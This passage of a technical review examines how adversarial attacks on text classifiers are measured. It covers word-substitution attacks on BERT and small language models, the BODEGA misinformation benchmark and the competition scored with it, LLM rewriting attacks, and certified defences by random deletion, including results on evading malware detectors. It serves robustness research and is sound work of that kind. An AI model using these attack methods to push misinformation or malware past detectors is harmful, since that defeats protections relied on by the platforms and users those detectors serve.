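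The bandit method's mathematical guarantee is very weak at the published settings. It ensures only that the chosen set's p_S is within 0.9 of the best possible, with a probability of at least 15%. Since p_S lies between 0 and 1, nearly any set would qualify. Replacing the words in a pivot set also may not change the label, even if keeping them is enough to preserve it. In a review that contains both "great" and "superb", for example, "superb" may preserve the label after "great" is replaced.

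Liang and colleagues tested eight target models, including the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B with and without fine-tuning. The zero-shot version is only prompted for the label. The table shows PivotAttack's success rate after at most 100 queries, then the rate for the best of seven other hard-label attacks.

| Dataset | BERT | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 9.7% / 9.7% | 16.1% / 14.1% | 3.9% / 3.7% |
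| Yahoo questions | 39.7% / 39.0% | 93.5% / 93.1% | 46.2% / 45.8% |
| Film sentences (MR) | 47.5% / 41.3% | 44.1% / 43.1% | 32.1% / 30.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 15.5% / 16.3% | 21.8% / 23.7% | 6.5% / 6.3% |
| Film phrases (SST-2) | 30.6% / 27.2% | 52.6% / 49.6% | 29.6% / 26.8% |

In its successful attacks on the fine-tuned model, PivotAttack changed 1.2% to 6.4% of the words. It had the highest success rate against that model on all five datasets, but its lead was 0.4 points or less on three of them. The figures are averages of three runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

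The 93.5% success rate on Yahoo questions is weak evidence of the attack's strength. The zero-shot model chose the right topic out of ten for only 23.7% of questions, so there were few correct answers to overturn, and the model may have only narrowly favored many of those. Its accuracy after the attack would be about 1.5%, while the fine-tuned model's would fall from 64.0% to about 34%.

### How much of the lead comes from the search?

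Liang and colleagues also removed parts of PivotAttack one at a time, using a recurrent network as the target and 100 queries. When random words replaced the pivot set, the success rate fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on film sentences. This version still beat six of the seven competing attacks on Yelp and four of the seven on film sentences. Most of PivotAttack's success therefore doesn't depend on finding the pivot set.

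Another removal points to the edit budget. PivotAttack skips candidates that change too large a share of the words, but its limit rises with the number of unused queries:

limit = min(maximum, base + queries left / words in the text)

For a 20-word sentence with 20 queries left, the second expression is above 100%, so the maximum applies, but the paper doesn't give its value. In the paper's test with a fixed limit of 10% of words, PivotAttack's success rate fell to 14.4% on Yelp and 47.2% on film sentences, which would put it second on Yelp and third on film sentences.

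The PivotAttack paper doesn't state how many words the competing attacks could change. It excludes SST-2 phrases of ten or fewer words as too short for its edit limit, which suggests a general limit of about one word in ten. If the other attacks were held to that limit and PivotAttack wasn't, its lead over them on the recurrent network came from a looser limit.

### LBA

Like many hard-label attacks, LBA, from July 2026, starts with random replacements and then works back towards the original text. It edits only the positions it changed at the start. At each step it picks one of them at random, tries a random synonym there, and computes an acceptance rate from

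π = A × Q

A is higher for positions that have often been involved in changing the label. Q combines similarity of meaning (weight 0.25), the reduction in changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10). LBA queries the target model only for candidates that LBA accepts, so rejected candidates use no queries. If the label is still wrong, LBA tries to restore more of the original words.

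Guo and colleagues argue that greedy attacks settle on a position too early, whereas LBA can revisit its choices. But their formula for A uses an exponential of the raw count of label changes, so a position with ten changes gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of one with five. LBA may therefore also settle on a few positions early.

They based the query budgets on what TextFooler needs, from 50 to 150 queries for film sentences and from 400 to 1,000 for full IMDb reviews. All the hard-label attacks start from the same random procedure, and the paper gives them a single success rate. This makes the comparison of changed words unusually fair, because every average covers the same texts. These are the results for film sentences and BERT:

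| Share of words changed | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBA | 14.03% | 12.41% | 12.05% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.56% | 16.91% | 15.76% |
| LeapAttack | 23.63% | 16.96% | 14.66% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.15% | 16.23% | 14.42% |
| HLA | 30.95% | 27.17% | 24.14% |
| Success rate of all five | 90.66% | 93.57% | 94.61% |

The ranking of TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack reverses from the first column to the last. LBA leads in every column, but its lead over the next best attack shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.4. Guo and colleagues chose the weights in Q by testing LBA on BERT and film sentences with 100 queries, so the middle column compares an attack tuned for that setting with others that may not have been.

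The tests on language models used only the smallest query budgets. With 50 queries per film sentence, the attacks shared a success rate of 89.58% on LLaMA 2, 96.61% on Vicuna and 71.68% on a GPT-4o model. LBA changed 14.88% of the words on LLaMA 2, 11.37% on Vicuna and 19.78% on the GPT-4o model, compared with about 21%, 15% and 32% for the next best attack on each. All three models are well behind current systems.

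Changing fewer words made only a modest difference to readability. GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the unaltered film sentences. When the sentences had been altered to fool BERT with 50 queries, it gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's and 60.6% of HLA's, although HLA had changed more than twice as many words. One of LBA's successful attacks on LLaMA 2 changed a restaurant's "top notch" service to "top buttocks".

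### Did the older attacks have enough queries?

Both 2026 papers test older attacks with very few queries. Liang and colleagues describe HLBB, a genetic attack that Guo and colleagues call HLA, as query-intensive. A genetic search with a population of 60, the size Yoo and colleagues used, couldn't query each member twice with 100 queries. Neither 2026 paper gives the query budgets its competitors were designed for, or reports whether anyone adjusted settings such as population size for the smaller budgets.

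A small query budget is a fair test if the attacker has only 100 queries, but it doesn't show which search is better in general. HLA's share of changed words was still falling at 150 queries.

### The same attacks in two papers

Three older attacks appear in both papers, with the same dataset, type of target model and budget of 100 queries. For each attack, the table shows the success rate against BERT on film sentences, followed by the share of words changed.

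| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LeapAttack | 93.6% / 17.0% | 37.6% / 5.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 93.6% / 16.9% | 37.0% / 4.9% |
| HLA (HLBB) | 93.6% / 27.2% | 36.6% / 5.3% |
| The paper's own attack | 93.6% / 12.4% | 47.5% / 5.9% |

The gap of more than 55 points is probably due to the edit budget. In the first column, an attack succeeds as soon as random replacements change the label, however many words that takes, whereas in the second, a text with too many changed words probably counts as a failure. The papers also used different samples of sentences and possibly different copies of BERT, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

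The lack of an edit limit also explains an odd result in the LBA tests. With 50 queries, the attacks that saw only labels succeeded on 90.66% of film sentences, whereas TextFooler, which also saw confidence scores, succeeded on 13.69%. TextFooler chose its replacements carefully, one word at a time, and ran out of queries, while the other attacks replaced words at random until they succeeded.

The table can't show whether LBA or PivotAttack is better, since neither paper tests the other's attack. LBA succeeds about twice as often but changes about twice as many words. Comparing the two would require knowing how many texts LBA flips while changing, say, at most 10% of the words.

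### Averaging over successes only

The average number of edits usually covers only successful attacks, which can make the better attack look worse. Suppose attack A flips the labels of 40 texts out of 100, with two edits each. Attack B flips the same 40 with two edits each, and another 40 with six edits each. The averages are

A: (40 × 2) / 40 = 2 edits

B: (40 × 2 + 40 × 6) / 80 = 4 edits

B does at least as well as A on every text. Its average number of edits is twice A's only because it also succeeds on texts where A fails. Giving up after five edits would lower B's average to 2 but lose half of its successes.

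The query averages in the tests by Yoo and colleagues have the same problem. Particle swarm optimisation succeeded on more of the long Yelp reviews than any other method, and the extra reviews were probably hard, so they would have raised its average. The averages also leave out failed attacks, which can use the most queries because the search runs to its end.

Yoo and colleagues compared the number of changed words only on texts that every method had flipped. On such film sentences, with WordNet and BERT, beam search changed 10.1% of the words and particle swarm optimisation changed 16.1%. This restriction removes the bias, but it also removes the hard texts. A and B would be equal at two edits, and the comparison would leave out B's other 40 successes.

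Guo and colleagues instead exclude an attack from the text-quality comparison if its success rate is more than 20 percentage points below the others. But a gap of 19 points would still distort the averages, and the rule leaves the excluded attacks with no text-quality comparison.

### Counting failures as unsolved

A better way is to keep all 100 texts and ask how many an attack has flipped within each edit budget:

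| Edit budget | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 to 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 or more | 40% | 80% |

A failure counts as unsolved at every budget, so it doesn't need to be assigned a number of edits. Because B's curve is never below A's, any score that gives failures zero and never increases with the number of edits, including either form of NAD, ranks B at least as high as A.

Adding a query limit in the same way gives S(k, q), the share of attacked texts that an attack has flipped with at most k edits and at most q queries. A hard-label attack might first flip a text after 30 queries with seven edits, then reduce the edits to four after 80 queries and to two after 140. With a budget of three edits, this text counts as flipped at 150 queries but not at 100. With a budget of five, it counts as flipped at both.

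For LBA, one long run with a log of its progress would give the whole curve, because the algorithm doesn't depend on how many queries are left. PivotAttack needs a separate run for each query budget. With a budget of 500, it may use the first 400 queries to look for pivot words, so its state after 100 queries of that run wouldn't show how well it does with a budget of 100.

### Where two curves cross

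Often neither attack is ahead at every budget. Guo and colleagues report these success rates for two attacks that read confidence scores, again on film sentences and BERT:

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 32.57% | 58.92% | 63.28% |
| TextFooler | 13.69% | 51.87% | 73.24% |

If the points are joined by straight lines, the lines for the two attacks cross at about 120 queries. TextFooler probably starts slowly because it uses its first 20 or so queries to rank the words. Which attack is stronger depends on whether the attacker can make 100 queries or 150, so we can't determine it by averaging the three columns. The two attacks also allow different edits, since TextBugger can misspell words, so we can't tell from the crossing which has the better search.

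Yoo and colleagues plot attack success against the number of queries. Every method in a plot has the same search space, so the curves isolate the effect of the search method. On film-review sentences and Yelp reviews, the ranking methods lead at first, but greedy and beam search overtake them as the number of queries grows. At the smallest query budgets, random order does better than ranking by deletion, which is still testing the words.

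The curves of two attacks can also cross as the number of allowed edits grows. If attack C flips 50% of texts with two edits and no more with further edits, while attack D flips 30% with two edits and 80% with six, then C is better when the limit is two edits and D is better when it is six. The tournament on bank histories fixed the limit at ten edits, so it compared attacks at only one point on such a curve.

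Near the point where two attacks' success rates cross, the gap between them may also be due to chance. The percentages for TextBugger and TextFooler are consistent with 482 attacked sentences, so at 100 queries TextBugger had flipped 284 and TextFooler 250. If TextBugger flipped all of TextFooler's 250 and another 34, the difference is almost six times its standard error (34/√34). If TextBugger alone flipped 134 sentences and TextFooler alone flipped 100, the difference is only about 2.2 times its standard error (34/√234). The success rates are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a count of the sentences that each attack alone flipped.

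## Misinformation classifiers and a score that combines success with similarity

BODEGA is a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that flag misinformation. It runs every attack on the same texts and models and ranks them by a single score. Like NAD, this score combines success with similarity to the original text, but it measures similarity by meaning and spelling instead of counting changed tokens.

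### Four tasks, four target models

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built BODEGA from four existing datasets, each with about 400 texts to attack. In every task the model chooses between credible and non-credible:

- Partisan news: does a news article come from a strongly partisan source?
- Propaganda: does a sentence use a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving?
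- Fact checking: do passages from Wikipedia support a claim or refute it?
- Rumours: does a Twitter thread, including the replies, start from a rumour?

The attacker may change any part of the text, including the Wikipedia passages and other people's replies. The paper's justification is that anyone can edit Wikipedia or reply from an anonymous account.

The target models are a recurrent network, BERT, and two sizes of Gemma, an open language model from Google. The attacker sees the model's confidence scores and knows its training data and general design, but not its parameters.

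In BODEGA's untargeted setting, any changed prediction counts as a success, even one that corrects a mistake. The targeted setting uses only non-credible texts that the model flagged before the attack, so each success is misinformation that gets through. The choice of setting matters a lot for rumours, where the best attack on BERT scored 0.20 with 4,425 queries per text in the untargeted setting and 0.39 with 174 queries in the targeted one.

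BODEGA sets no query budget. It records the average number of queries over all texts, including those where the attack fails, but the score does not include this number. On the propaganda sentences, GeneticAttack ranks first with a score of 0.49 and 887 queries per text, just ahead of BERT-Attack with a score of 0.46 and 76 queries per text.

### Multiplying three factors

The BODEGA score of one attacked text is

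score = success × meaning × characters

The success factor is 1 if the prediction changed and 0 if it did not. The character factor is

characters = 1 − (Levenshtein distance in characters) / (length of the longer text)

An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, with failures counting as zero.

The meaning factor comes from BLEURT, a model that scores how similar two sentences are. *BLEURT* (2020) presents it as a way to grade machine-written text against a reference, such as a machine translation against a human one. *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) describes its training in three steps. It starts as an ordinary BERT. It is then trained on many Wikipedia sentences paired with damaged copies, which software makes by dropping words, refilling blanks, or translating the sentence into another language and back. For each pair, it learns to predict several older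 similarity scores and whether one sentence follows from the other. Finally, it is trained on data from the task at hand.

BLEURT compares single sentences, so for longer texts BODEGA pairs each sentence with its closest counterpart and averages the similarity scores. For fact-checking, BODEGA compares the original evidence with the new evidence and the original claim with the new claim. If an attack changes only the claim, half of the average comes from the unchanged evidence. A claim with a similarity of 0.60 then gets a meaning factor of about 0.80, and even a claim with a similarity of zero gets about 0.50.

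One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. BERT-Attack changed "1986 film" to "1987 film" in a claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters*, which is a 1986 film according to the evidence. The character factor is above 0.99, but the new claim is false, so a classifier is correct to stop labelling it credible.

The example comes from a manual check of BERT-Attack's 20 highest-scoring attacks on the recurrent network in each task. Przybyła and colleagues judged that the original label might no longer apply to eight of the rumour threads, five of the fact-checking texts, one of the news articles and none of the propaganda sentences.

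### A misspelling and a paraphrase

Suppose a classifier flags the sentence "The mayor hid a report." Attack M misspells one word to produce "The mayor hid a repart." Attack P rewrites the sentence as "The city's leader concealed a study." Both change the prediction, so both have a success factor of 1.

The original has 23 characters including the full stop, and M changes one, so its character factor is 1 − 1/23 = 0.96. P has 36 characters and is 25 edits away from the original, so its factor is 1 − 25/36 = 0.31. Suppose the meaning model scores M at 0.75, because "repart" is not in its vocabulary, and P at 0.90.

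| Attack | Meaning | Characters | BODEGA score | Without the character factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, misspelling | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| P, paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.90 |

P would rank first if the character factor were left out. When the factor is included, P could not score above 0.31 even with a perfect rating from the meaning model.

Changing the meaning model can also reverse the order of P and M, but in this example the two models would have to disagree by a large amount. If another model still gave P 0.90 but treated "repart" as nonsense and gave M 0.25, M would score 0.24, which is lower than P's score.

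When two attacks have similar character factors, a slight disagreement between measures of meaning is enough to reverse their ranking. *TransFool* (2023), a paper on attacks against translation models, reports such a disagreement. On one English–French model, a sentence encoder rated a nearest-neighbour attack slightly closer in meaning to the original than TransFool, at 0.85 to 0.84. A version of BLEURT rated TransFool closer, at 0.70 to 0.67.

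### Six teams and their readers

The score decided the 2024 InCrediblAE competition, which was Task 6 of the CheckThat! lab at the CLEF conference. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that six teams attacked three models on five tasks. The tasks were BODEGA's four plus one on tweets about Covid-19. The models were a recurrent network, BERT, and a RoBERTa that the organisers had retrained on attacked texts.

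OpenFact, which combined several word-replacement attacks, won with an average score of 0.746. TextTrojaners came second with 0.707, and no other team reached 0.50. SINAI, which replaced letters with lookalikes, such as l with 1, came last with 0.351, lower than the older BERT-Attack, which scored 0.426.

The organisers then took 100 successful fact-checking attacks on RoBERTa from each team and had people judge whether the altered text kept its original meaning. The table shows these judgments beside the automatic scores for the same task and model. The last column is the share of predictions changed multiplied by the share of successful attacks judged to have kept the meaning.

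| Team | Predictions changed | Meaning factor | BODEGA score | Judged to keep the meaning | Changed and meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 0.07 |
| OpenFact | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 0.11 |
| TurQUaz | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 0.62 |
| Palöri | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 0.14 |
| MMU_NLP | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 0.65 |
| SINAI | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 0.50 |

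The readers' order is almost the reverse of BODEGA's, partly because they saw only successful attacks and so couldn't penalise SINAI for failing half the time. The last column corrects for that, which puts MMU_NLP and TurQUaz ahead of SINAI, but the two leaders of the competition stay near the bottom.

Most of the disagreement comes from the meaning factor. TextTrojaners scores higher on it than MMU_NLP, although readers thought 7% of TextTrojaners' examples kept their meaning, compared with 96% of MMU_NLP's. Giving the factor more weight would hardly help, since SINAI would overtake OpenFact only if the factor were raised to about the eighth power.

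*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely cause. In the TextTrojaners attack, the search collects several versions that fool the model and submits the one with the highest BLEURT score. BLEURT was therefore used both to select the examples and to grade them, which is the same problem as with TFAdjusted's grammar checker.

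Readers judged that 63% of Fazla and colleagues' adversarial examples changed the meaning of the original text and 30% made no sense. The team suspects that the meaning changed because the replacement words came from a language model, as they do in BAE and CLARE, and that the nonsense came from allowing the attack to delete words.

The readers judged only one of the 15 combinations of task and model. The organisers chose fact checking because small changes matter most in that task, so the score may match readers' judgements better on propaganda or news. The two people who first judged each example agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). This disagreement could make the difference between 7% and 14% uncertain, but not the much larger difference between 7% and 96%.

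The organisers acknowledge a limit to SINAI's 99%. Readers were asked about meaning, but someone who sees a post full of odd letters may distrust it.

### When the whole sentence changes

Edit counts are a poor guide to meaning when an attack replaces single words, and a worse one when a language model rewrites the whole sentence. For example, changing "The mayor hid a report" to "The city's leader concealed a study" takes four word edits and largely keeps the meaning. Changing it to "The city's leader published a study" also takes four, but reverses the meaning. Changing it to "The mayor read a report" takes only one edit and also changes the claim.

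*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) applies the BODEGA score to text rewritten by a language model. Its attack, TREPAT, has two versions. One submits the model's rewrite unchanged. The other splits the rewrite into edits of a few words each and applies them gradually until the classifier's prediction changes. Both were limited to 50 queries per text.

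The table shows the BODEGA scores for attacks on BERT, first with the character factor and then without it. The scores without it are the share of changed predictions multiplied by the mean meaning factor.

| Task | Whole rewrite | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.156 / 0.302 | 0.231 / 0.276 |
| Fact checking | 0.378 / 0.472 | 0.335 / 0.363 |
| Rumours | 0.099 / 0.119 | 0.118 / 0.124 |
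| Partisan news | 0.265 / 0.270 | 0.172 / 0.173 |

The character factor determines which version scores best on the propaganda sentences. It makes almost no difference on news articles, because they average about 700 words and even a rewritten passage is a small part of the text.

The query budget affected the ranking too. BERT-Attack scored 0.60 against BERT on news articles with unlimited queries, but 0 when limited to 50. Like TextFooler, it starts by ranking the words, which uses up 50 queries long before it reaches the end of an article.

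After the competition, Przybyła and colleagues no longer trusted the automatic measures, so they also asked two linguists to compare TREPAT's texts with those of the best older attack, without telling them which was which. When the linguists had a preference, they thought TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64% of propaganda sentences, rising to 75% of news articles. For fact checking, they found its language more natural in only 40% of cases. The linguists judged the texts only against each other, so they could prefer TREPAT's text even when neither kept the original meaning.

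### What replaces the edit count

Later papers on rewriting mostly use a similarity score, a check of the content, or both. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), on attacks against automated peer review, still reports character-level change, but separately from a similarity score. It divides the number of character edits by the average length of the two sentences, while BODEGA divides by the length of the longer one. For attack P above, this gives 25/29.5, or 85% changed, compared with the 69% implied by BODEGA's formula. The measure can exceed 100% when the two lengths differ greatly.

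Similarity scores can miss antonyms, as TextFooler's sentence filter did. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) argues that BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words in context, has the same weakness, and that BERT handles negation poorly. The paper also reports similarity ratings from language models.

In *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a rewritten claim can count as a success only if it exceeds a similarity threshold, passes a yes/no check that its core assertion is unchanged, and reads coherently. The attack succeeded 46.92% of the time on average against four fact-checking systems, with at most ten queries per claim. Human evaluators also assessed the results.

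*DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) checks rewrites with embedding similarity and an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. People then review the rewrites that score below the thresholds, because a valid rewrite may score badly. This review can restore valid attacks that the software rejected but can't remove invalid ones that it accepted, so it can only raise the success rate.

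### Did the false claim survive?

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, check the content of a rewrite directly. They use false claims from FEVER, the dataset behind BODEGA's fact-checking task, and hold the evidence fixed. Software splits each claim into small facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as a date or a "not". An entailment model then tests whether the rewrite still implies every original fact, and explicit rules compare dates and quantities. The resulting measure is

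valid success rate = (1/N) · Σ [prediction changed] · [every original fact kept]

where N is the number of false claims that the target model first refuted. The rewrite may add new material, as long as the original false claim is still there.

In one example, the claim dates the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, but the evidence dates it to 2007. The language model Mistral-7B rewrote the claim with the year 2007, and the classifier no longer labelled it as refuted. An ordinary success rate counts this as a successful attack, although the rewrite corrected the error it was supposed to hide.

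The table shows four of the twenty combinations that Cen and colleagues tested. "Similar enough" counts the successes with a sentence-embedding similarity of at least 0.65.

| Rewriter and method | Target model | Changed predictions | Similar enough | False claim kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, leaving out details | Gemma-7B | 78.4% | 32.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1, leaving out details | Gemma-7B | 41.1% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
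| Mistral-7B, more complex wording | BERT | 90.0% | 60.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, more complex wording | BERT | 57.1% | 55.3% | 51.7% |

In the first row, 294 of 375 attacks changed the prediction, and only one of those kept the false claim. The similarity filter would have let 120 through. In the last two rows, the ranking of the rewriters reverses when an attack counts only if it keeps the false claim.

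The automatic check matched two experts' labels on 87.5% of 400 rewrites. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted about 40 of the 220 invalid rewrites, or 18%. Mistral's complex rewrites changed 298 of BERT's predictions, and 50 of those rewrites passed the check. If all 298 had been invalid, an 18% error rate would have passed about 54, so the 15.1% could consist entirely of invalid rewrites accepted by mistake. That error rate could not explain GPT-4.1's lead, because 171 of its 189 successes passed.

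In a small follow-up, Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 restore the lost claim in 40 successful but invalid rewrites, with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the check, but only nine still fooled the classifier. Most of these attacks had worked because the rewrite no longer made the original claim.

### Hidden exchange rates

SCPN, a paraphrasing program in the BODEGA tests, gives the clearest reason to multiply success by similarity. It changed 82% of predictions on partisan news, so by success rate alone it would rank second of eight attacks. But its meaning factor averaged 0.09 and its character factor 0.02, so its BODEGA score rounds to 0.00. The low character factor suggests that the output was far shorter than the article.

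BODEGA multiplies the factors, so SCPN's high success rate can't make up for its lack of similarity, as it could with a sum or an average. Multiplying still produces one ranking. It also avoids the need to set a similarity threshold, which would be difficult because nobody knows how many words one can swap in a news report before it loses its credibility.

However, a high factor in the product can still make up for a low one, as long as none is close to zero. Attacks can therefore tie even when nothing about misinformation makes them equally good for an attacker. An attack that changes every prediction at a combined similarity of 0.50 ties with one that changes half of them with no visible edits. A text with a meaning factor of 0.50 and a character factor of 1.00 ties with one that has the reverse, though the first may make a different claim and the second may be a perfect paraphrase.

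The penalty for a replacement also depends on the length of the text. Replacing a ten-letter word with another of the same length lowers the character factor by up to 7% in a sentence of 140 characters, but by at most 0.25% in an article of 4,000. The penalty in the article is this small even if the word is in the headline.

In the BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues suggest weighting the factors differently for each kind of text, which would require a study with human annotators to find the weights. They had also tried other meaning models, but none was clearly best. The competition has since shown that weights alone would not be enough for fact checking, where ranking the teams by the meaning factor gave the wrong order.

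The valid success rate in *AtomEval* is a product too, but both of its factors are either 0 or 1. A rewrite that loses the claim scores 0, however fluent it is or however few characters it changes, so there is no need to choose how to weigh success against similarity. But the measure doesn't distinguish a light edit from a rewrite that buries the claim in unrelated detail, and one wrong decision by the software adds or removes a full point.

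## Guarantees against a bounded number of edits

An attack that changes a prediction with nine edits proves that nine are enough, but a better search might have done it with eight. A better search might also succeed where an attack failed, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the model's prediction can't be changed.

GAMMA attacks malware detectors by appending sections of harmless programs to a malicious file. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) report in *RS-Del* that GAMMA got 54.1% of files past a defended detector when it searched against that detector directly. When it instead prepared the files against an undefended version, 99.6% got past the defended one. Most of the files on which the direct search failed could therefore still be changed to get past the defended detector.

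A certificate is a proof that no set of edits up to a stated size, the certified radius, changes the model's prediction. If a text has a certified radius of six and an attack changes the prediction with nine edits, the minimum number of edits needed to change it is seven, eight or nine.

The same reasoning applies to a whole dataset. Suppose that, of the texts a model first classified correctly, an attack limited to two edits flips 30% and certificates with a radius of at least two cover 45%. The remaining 25% are unresolved, though a stronger attack or a better proof could resolve them. Papers usually report certified accuracy, the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

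### Deleting tokens and voting

RS-Del turns an ordinary classifier into one with certificates. It makes many copies of the input and independently deletes each token of each copy with probability p. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label is the prediction.

Suppose p is 0.9 and an attacker changes "a dull film" to "a witty film". The changed word is missing from 90% of the copies of each text. Those copies contain only what remains of "a" and "film", with the same probabilities for both texts, so the classifier's votes on them are split the same way. Only the other 10% of copies can make the vote shares differ.

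With r replaced words, all of them vanish with probability p^r. Let q be the share of votes for the original label among the copies where they vanish, and let a and b be the shares among the remaining copies of the original and the edited text:

original vote share m = p^r · q + (1 − p^r) · a

edited vote share = p^r · q + (1 − p^r) · b

In the worst case a is 1 and b is 0, so the vote share falls by 1 − p^r. Insertions and deletions can't do more damage than replacements, because each leaves an unmatched token in only one of the two texts. With two classes, the prediction is therefore safe against any r edits as long as

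m − 1 + p^r > 1/2

Huang and colleagues prove the same bound. (One line of their printed proof has a minus sign before p^r, but the theorem correctly has a plus.) With p = 0.9 and m = 0.99, six edits leave at least 0.99 − 1 + 0.531 = 0.521 of the votes, while seven could leave only 0.468, so the certified radius is six.

Even with a unanimous vote, the certified radius can't exceed the largest r for which p^r is above 1/2, which is also six for p = 0.9. Certifying the ten edits allowed in the tournament on bank histories would require a deletion probability p above 0.933, which leaves about 20 of 300 transactions in each copy. The averaged network tested after that tournament kept 90% of the transactions in each sample, or roughly p = 0.1. This bound can't certify even one edit at that p, so the only evidence of the network's robustness is that attacks on it failed.

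With more than two classes, the runner-up may gain up to 1 − p^r while the leader loses as much. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, a version of the method for text, therefore require the leader's margin to exceed twice that amount:

m − m′ > 2 · (1 − p^r)

Here m′ is the runner-up's vote share. If p is 0.9 and the leader has 90% of the votes, the radius is five when the runner-up has 5% and four when it has the remaining 10%.

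### Added purchases and the direction of an edit

The radius of six holds for any mixture of edits. An attacker limited to one kind of edit is easier to guard against, but the radius then depends on whether defenders certify the original sequence or the possibly edited one they receive.

In one example, a bank classifies a client's history by a vote over random copies, each of which omits any given purchase with probability p = 0.9, and a share m = 0.99 of the copies vote for the predicted label. If the bank certifies the clean history, that label keeps a vote share of at least p^k · m after the client adds k purchases, which stays above one half for up to six purchases. If the bank certifies the history it receives, which may already contain added purchases, the radius is 37. With 37 added purchases, 2.03% of the copies omit all of them, and only 1% of all copies voted for the other label.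 Even if every vote for the other label came from the copies that omit all the added purchases, those votes would make up less than half of those copies, so the bank would have made the same prediction without the added purchases.

In both papers by Huang and colleagues, the radii in the tables count the edits that turn the other sequence into the certified one. Their radius for insertions, 37 here, therefore covers added purchases only in the second case. Applying it to a clean history would give more than six times the proven number. *AdaptDel* (2025), a follow-up with adaptable deletion rates, shows the direction with an arrow in its notation for distance. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which uses the CERT-ED certificate and adds a proxy certificate for insertions, notes that the sets reachable by insertion and by deletion are inverses of each other.

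### Malware, counted in bytes

Trying every file within 128 byte edits would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries. RS-Del needs 1,000 shortened copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate. Because it estimates the vote share from a sample, it uses a lower confidence bound for m, and each certificate holds with probability at least 95%.

These results are for one set of Windows programs. The last column is the radius that a unanimous vote would give if the vote share were known exactly.

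| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 98.9% | | |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The medians are almost equal to the largest possible values, so the radius of a typical file reflects the chosen deletion rate more than the file itself. Even 4,000 identical votes only show that m is at least 0.99925, which alone lowers the radius at a 99.5% deletion rate from 138 to 137.

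At that rate, certified accuracy is 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Huang and colleagues compare this with a set of hand-written detection rules used in industry, where fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. Someone who knew such a rule could evade it by changing those bytes. However, the median radius is only about 0.06% of the file size.

A detector can work from copies that each keep only 0.5% of a file partly because the 1,000 copies together contain nearly all of it. The authors also suggest that signs of malware often occur in several places. With 95% of bytes deleted, certifying the 13,904 test files took 65 hours with unoptimised code, or about 17 seconds per file, while the undefended detector classified them all in five minutes.

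Most malware authors want a malicious file to look harmless, so the detector needs less protection against changes that make a harmless file look malicious. RS-Del can therefore use a lower threshold, such as calling a file malicious if 5% of the copies get that label. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, this raises the median radius for malicious files from 137 to 578 bytes and lowers it for harmless files from 137 to 10. A single median over both kinds of file would not show this difference. The share of missed malware stays at about 7%, because RS-Del also adjusts the underlying classifier.

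### Between the certificate and the attack

Huang and colleagues also attacked the detector, but used the version with 97% deletion, whose median radius is 22 bytes. The table shows the share of malicious files that evaded each detector and the median Levenshtein distance of each attack.

| Attack | Size of change | Undefended | With deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HField, edits header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
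| HDOS, edits an obsolete header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Disp, moves code (white-box) | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Slack, fills unused space (white-box) | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| GAMMA, appends harmless sections | 2.10 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

The certificates cover changes of about 22 bytes, and the smallest change that often worked was about 780 times as large. The fewest edits that would fool the detector on a typical file could lie anywhere between these two sizes. The attacks had no limit on edits and were not designed to minimize them, so much of the gap may come from the attacks rather than from a weak proof.

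According to the paper, the two header attacks tend to fall within its certificates. HField does, but HDOS changes 58 bytes, which is more than the median certified radius of the attacked detector. It would fall within the median radius only for versions that delete more. Both attacks also failed almost completely against the undefended detector, so their failure against the defended one is little evidence that the defence helped.

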